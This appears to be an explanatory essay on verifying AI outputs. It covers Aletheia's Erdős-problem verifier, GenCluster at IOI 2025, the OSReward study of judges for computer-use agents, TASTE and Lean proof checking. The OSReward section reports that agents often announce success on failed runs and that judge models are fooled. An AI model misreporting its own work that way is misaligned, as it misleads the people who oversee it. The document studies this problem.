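Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, did far better on competition problems, which have a clear statement and a known solution, than on research problems, which often have neither. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), human experts graded it at 95.1% on the advanced version of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level proof problems.

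In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running the agent Aletheia on 700 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and a public database listed as open. Its verifier reads proofs in ordinary language and decides which answers to pass on. Mathematicians then graded those answers.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems | 700 |
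| Answers the verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |

The other 137 graded answers were fundamentally flawed. The verifier therefore passed at least 22% of the flawed answers. That figure (137 of 625) assumes that every answer it held back was also flawed, and the rate was higher if some were correct. The verifier still saved a great deal of work, since the team could not have graded answers to all 700 problems.

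Fifty answers were valid proofs of something other than the intended statement, mostly because the problems contained ambiguous terms. Aletheia had not received the database's definitions, so it often used another accepted meaning, which could make the problem trivial.

Of the 13 answers that the experts accepted, five pointed to published solutions and four repeated results that the team later found in the literature. Only four seemed new, and two of those were partial. The count of seemingly new answers had once been nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts found earlier work.

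Expert grading is also an imperfect label. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first answer to Problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected that one important step relied only on "standard comparison theorems". They never agreed, so the paper uses a different answer from a later run.

The experiment took place in December 2025, so its success rate is weak evidence of what current models can solve. However capable the model, a valid proof does not necessarily answer the intended question, though a model that knows the definitions should misread fewer problems.

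### Programs that a computer can run

Unlike an informal proof, a program can be run to see what it does. The usual test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. A model can write both the input and the expected output, but if it has misread the task, the expected output will probably contain the same mistake as its program.

One way around this is to have the model write only the inputs and then compare the programs' outputs with one another. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used this approach in GenCluster, with gpt-oss-120b as the model. They tested it on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with six problems divided into 39 subtasks:

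1. The model writes 5,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input follows the rules of the subtask. GenCluster keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers approve it, and collects 100 inputs this way.
3. GenCluster runs every candidate on all 100 inputs and groups the candidates whose outputs are identical.
4. From each group, it takes the program with the longest reasoning. The model compares this program with those of ten randomly chosen groups, and GenCluster ranks the groups by wins.
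5. It submits up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, taking them from the highest-ranked groups first.

GenCluster scored 446.75 out of 600, which was enough for a gold medal and was 10 points above the best silver medalist's score. The comparison below uses the same pool of programs and the same submission limit.

| Rule for ranking the programs | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 300.10 |
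| Largest group first | 299.87 |
| Groups with the most common outputs first | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest reasoning from each group | 446.75 |

Voting on the outputs barely beat a random order, probably because the model rarely solved the hardest subtasks, so correct programs formed small groups. The tournament was much better at finding them, but it used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the programs had.

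GenCluster still depends partly on labels, however, because the contest's official grader scores each submission and a contestant keeps the best score on each subtask. GenCluster also uses those scores to decide when to move on to the next subtask. The result therefore shows that the tournament can narrow thousands of programs to a few dozen that often include a good one. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 groups. A developer who has to deliver one program without a grader would need a much better ranking.

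### What a finite test suite misses

Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of or a generator produced. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, it has a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests. Small inputs also won't reveal that a program is too slow on large ones. In GenCluster, a program that fails only in rare cases can end up in the same group as the correct ones, and comparing groups then can't separate them.

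Adding tests helps separate right programs from wrong ones, but Samadi and colleagues found that it also splits the pool into more, smaller groups. The judge then has more groups to rank, and the submission limit covers a smaller share of them.

The most useful tests are inputs on which two plausible programs give different outputs. Someone still has to work out which output is right. This may be easy for a small input, where a slow but simple program can try every possibility, and hard for a large one.

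### Did the agent finish the task?

When an agent operates a computer, a judge has to decide from a long record of screenshots, actions and comments whether the agent completed the task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs from web, mobile, Windows and Ubuntu tasks. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled the quarter of cases where the three disagreed. The models received the agent's full written history and its last five screenshots.

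The table shows acceptance rates for five judges, both on the full set and on 284 runs chosen because they were hard to judge.

| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs accepted (hard set) | Failed runs accepted (hard set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 66.3% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
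| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 40.1% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 42.4% |

If half the runs in a hard group succeeded, a run accepted by Claude Opus 4.8 would have a 70% chance of having succeeded, while one accepted by Qwen3-VL-30B would still have a 50% chance. Qwen3-VL-30B also judged the Online-Mind2Web results. It must have been stricter there, since it accepted less than a third of the runs at every setting reported above, but its leniency on OSReward is a reason to treat those success rates with caution.

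Two thirds of the judges' errors were accepting an incomplete task. Agents often end a failed run by announcing success, and the judges relied heavily on what the agent had written. Removing the agent's comments and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5% to 7%, about as many as running the same judge again at a temperature of 0.7.

Sun and colleagues also tested judges on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with its own checking programs. Across eight judges, 88% of the errors were false acceptances. Accuracy fell from 0.76 on shorter runs to 0.57 on runs of more than 16 steps, and the false acceptance rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37.

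Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge seeing only the last five screenshots, which often can't show whether every part of a long task was done. The drop may also occur because long runs fail more often. In the OSReward set, failed runs were much longer than successful ones. If that is also true of OSWorld, a judge that accepts nearly everything will be wrong more often on long runs, even if they are no harder to judge. Some of the recorded errors may also be mistakes in OSWorld's checking programs.

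Combining judges helped little because they tended to fail on the same runs. A vote among the three best was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. An oracle that took any correct verdict from the pool of judges would reach 99% accuracy, but with only two possible verdicts, it would do as well choosing from seven coin flips.

Training shifted the balance between accepting failed runs and rejecting successful ones. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, on about 97,000 judgments, then on failed runs that look successful. They used no hand labels for these, and kept a run only if several strong judges agreed on it almost unanimously. On the hard set, training cut the share of failed runs accepted from 85.9% to 42.4%, but it also cut the share of successful runs accepted from 97.7% to 66.3%. Balanced accuracy rose by only 6 points,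 from 55.9% to 61.9%, so a stricter standard accounts for much of the change.

These tests measured verdicts on single runs. Kwok and colleagues' gains on Terminal-Bench suggest that choosing the best of several runs may be easier, perhaps because the judge can compare them.

### Research proposals

Research proposals can't be checked by running them, and there is often no agreed standard for their success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

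Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The estimate for human researchers is 77%, based on how often scores from the other discussion pair gave the same preference. With 92 comparisons, each model's margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

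Generally more capable models have not scored better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance.

Fable 5 did much worse on pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. These pairs are the closest match to a selector's task, which is to choose among answers to one question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on same-question pairs, models pay too much attention to how directly a proposal answers the question, but 18 pairs are too few to measure the effect well.

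A reader of the *TASTE* (2026) post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might change both the labels and the model's choices. The labels also record only the researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could still be right.

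Models do better when experiments provide feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the level of the best human expert with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). This tests a different skill from judging a proposal in advance. A research group that can run small trials may therefore do better by testing several proposals than by asking a model which one looks best.

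### When a proof checker matches the oracle

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to judge the argument. The theorem and the proof are both in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. If a model writes 1,000 formal proofs of the same theorem and only one is valid, Lean finds it, as the oracle would.

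Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and it warns the user about any proof that contains one. Authors can also add their own axioms. The selector needs simple checks to reject proofs that use either in place of a step they should prove.

In January 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős Problem 397 with a simple counterexample, and Harmonic's Aristotle system wrote the proof in Lean. With the theorem stated correctly, nobody had to trust either model's judgment of the argument. Lean does not check whether a result is new, however, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

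Lean cannot check whether a theorem has been stated correctly, and a small error in the statement can make the theorem trivial. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 10 equals 0. If someone asks for a natural number n, other than 10, with n − 10 = 0, Lean will accept a proof that uses n = 3, although no such number exists in ordinary arithmetic.

A perfect checker would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments in Aletheia's results. But if each answer had come with its own formal version of the problem, all 63 technically correct answers could have passed, though only 13 of them (21%) addressed the intended problem. An expert can prevent many such cases by writing one formal statement in advance and requiring every candidate to prove it.

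Even a careful expert may copy an error from the source. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial version of Problem 75, whose wording the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then told Feng and colleagues that that wording did not express the problem Erdős had in mind.

The other remaining task is translating the argument into Lean. Only a tiny part of published mathematics exists in Lean, so a proof that relies on a recent theorem may need a formal proof of that theorem before Lean can accept it, even if the argument is sound. More attempts will eventually succeed if translation fails only occasionally, but if every candidate depends on the same missing theorem, they will all fail and the selector will return nothing, even when the pool contains a correct proof.

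Models can now do some of this work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes LeanMarathon, a system that translated seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems and left no step marked "sorry". Its developers describe the runs as autonomous.

A flawed proof can still be translated successfully into Lean, because the translating model may repair a gap along the way, as some of the graders in Naik and colleagues' tests did. Lean then guarantees the theorem and the formal proof, but not the original proof that a person might read.
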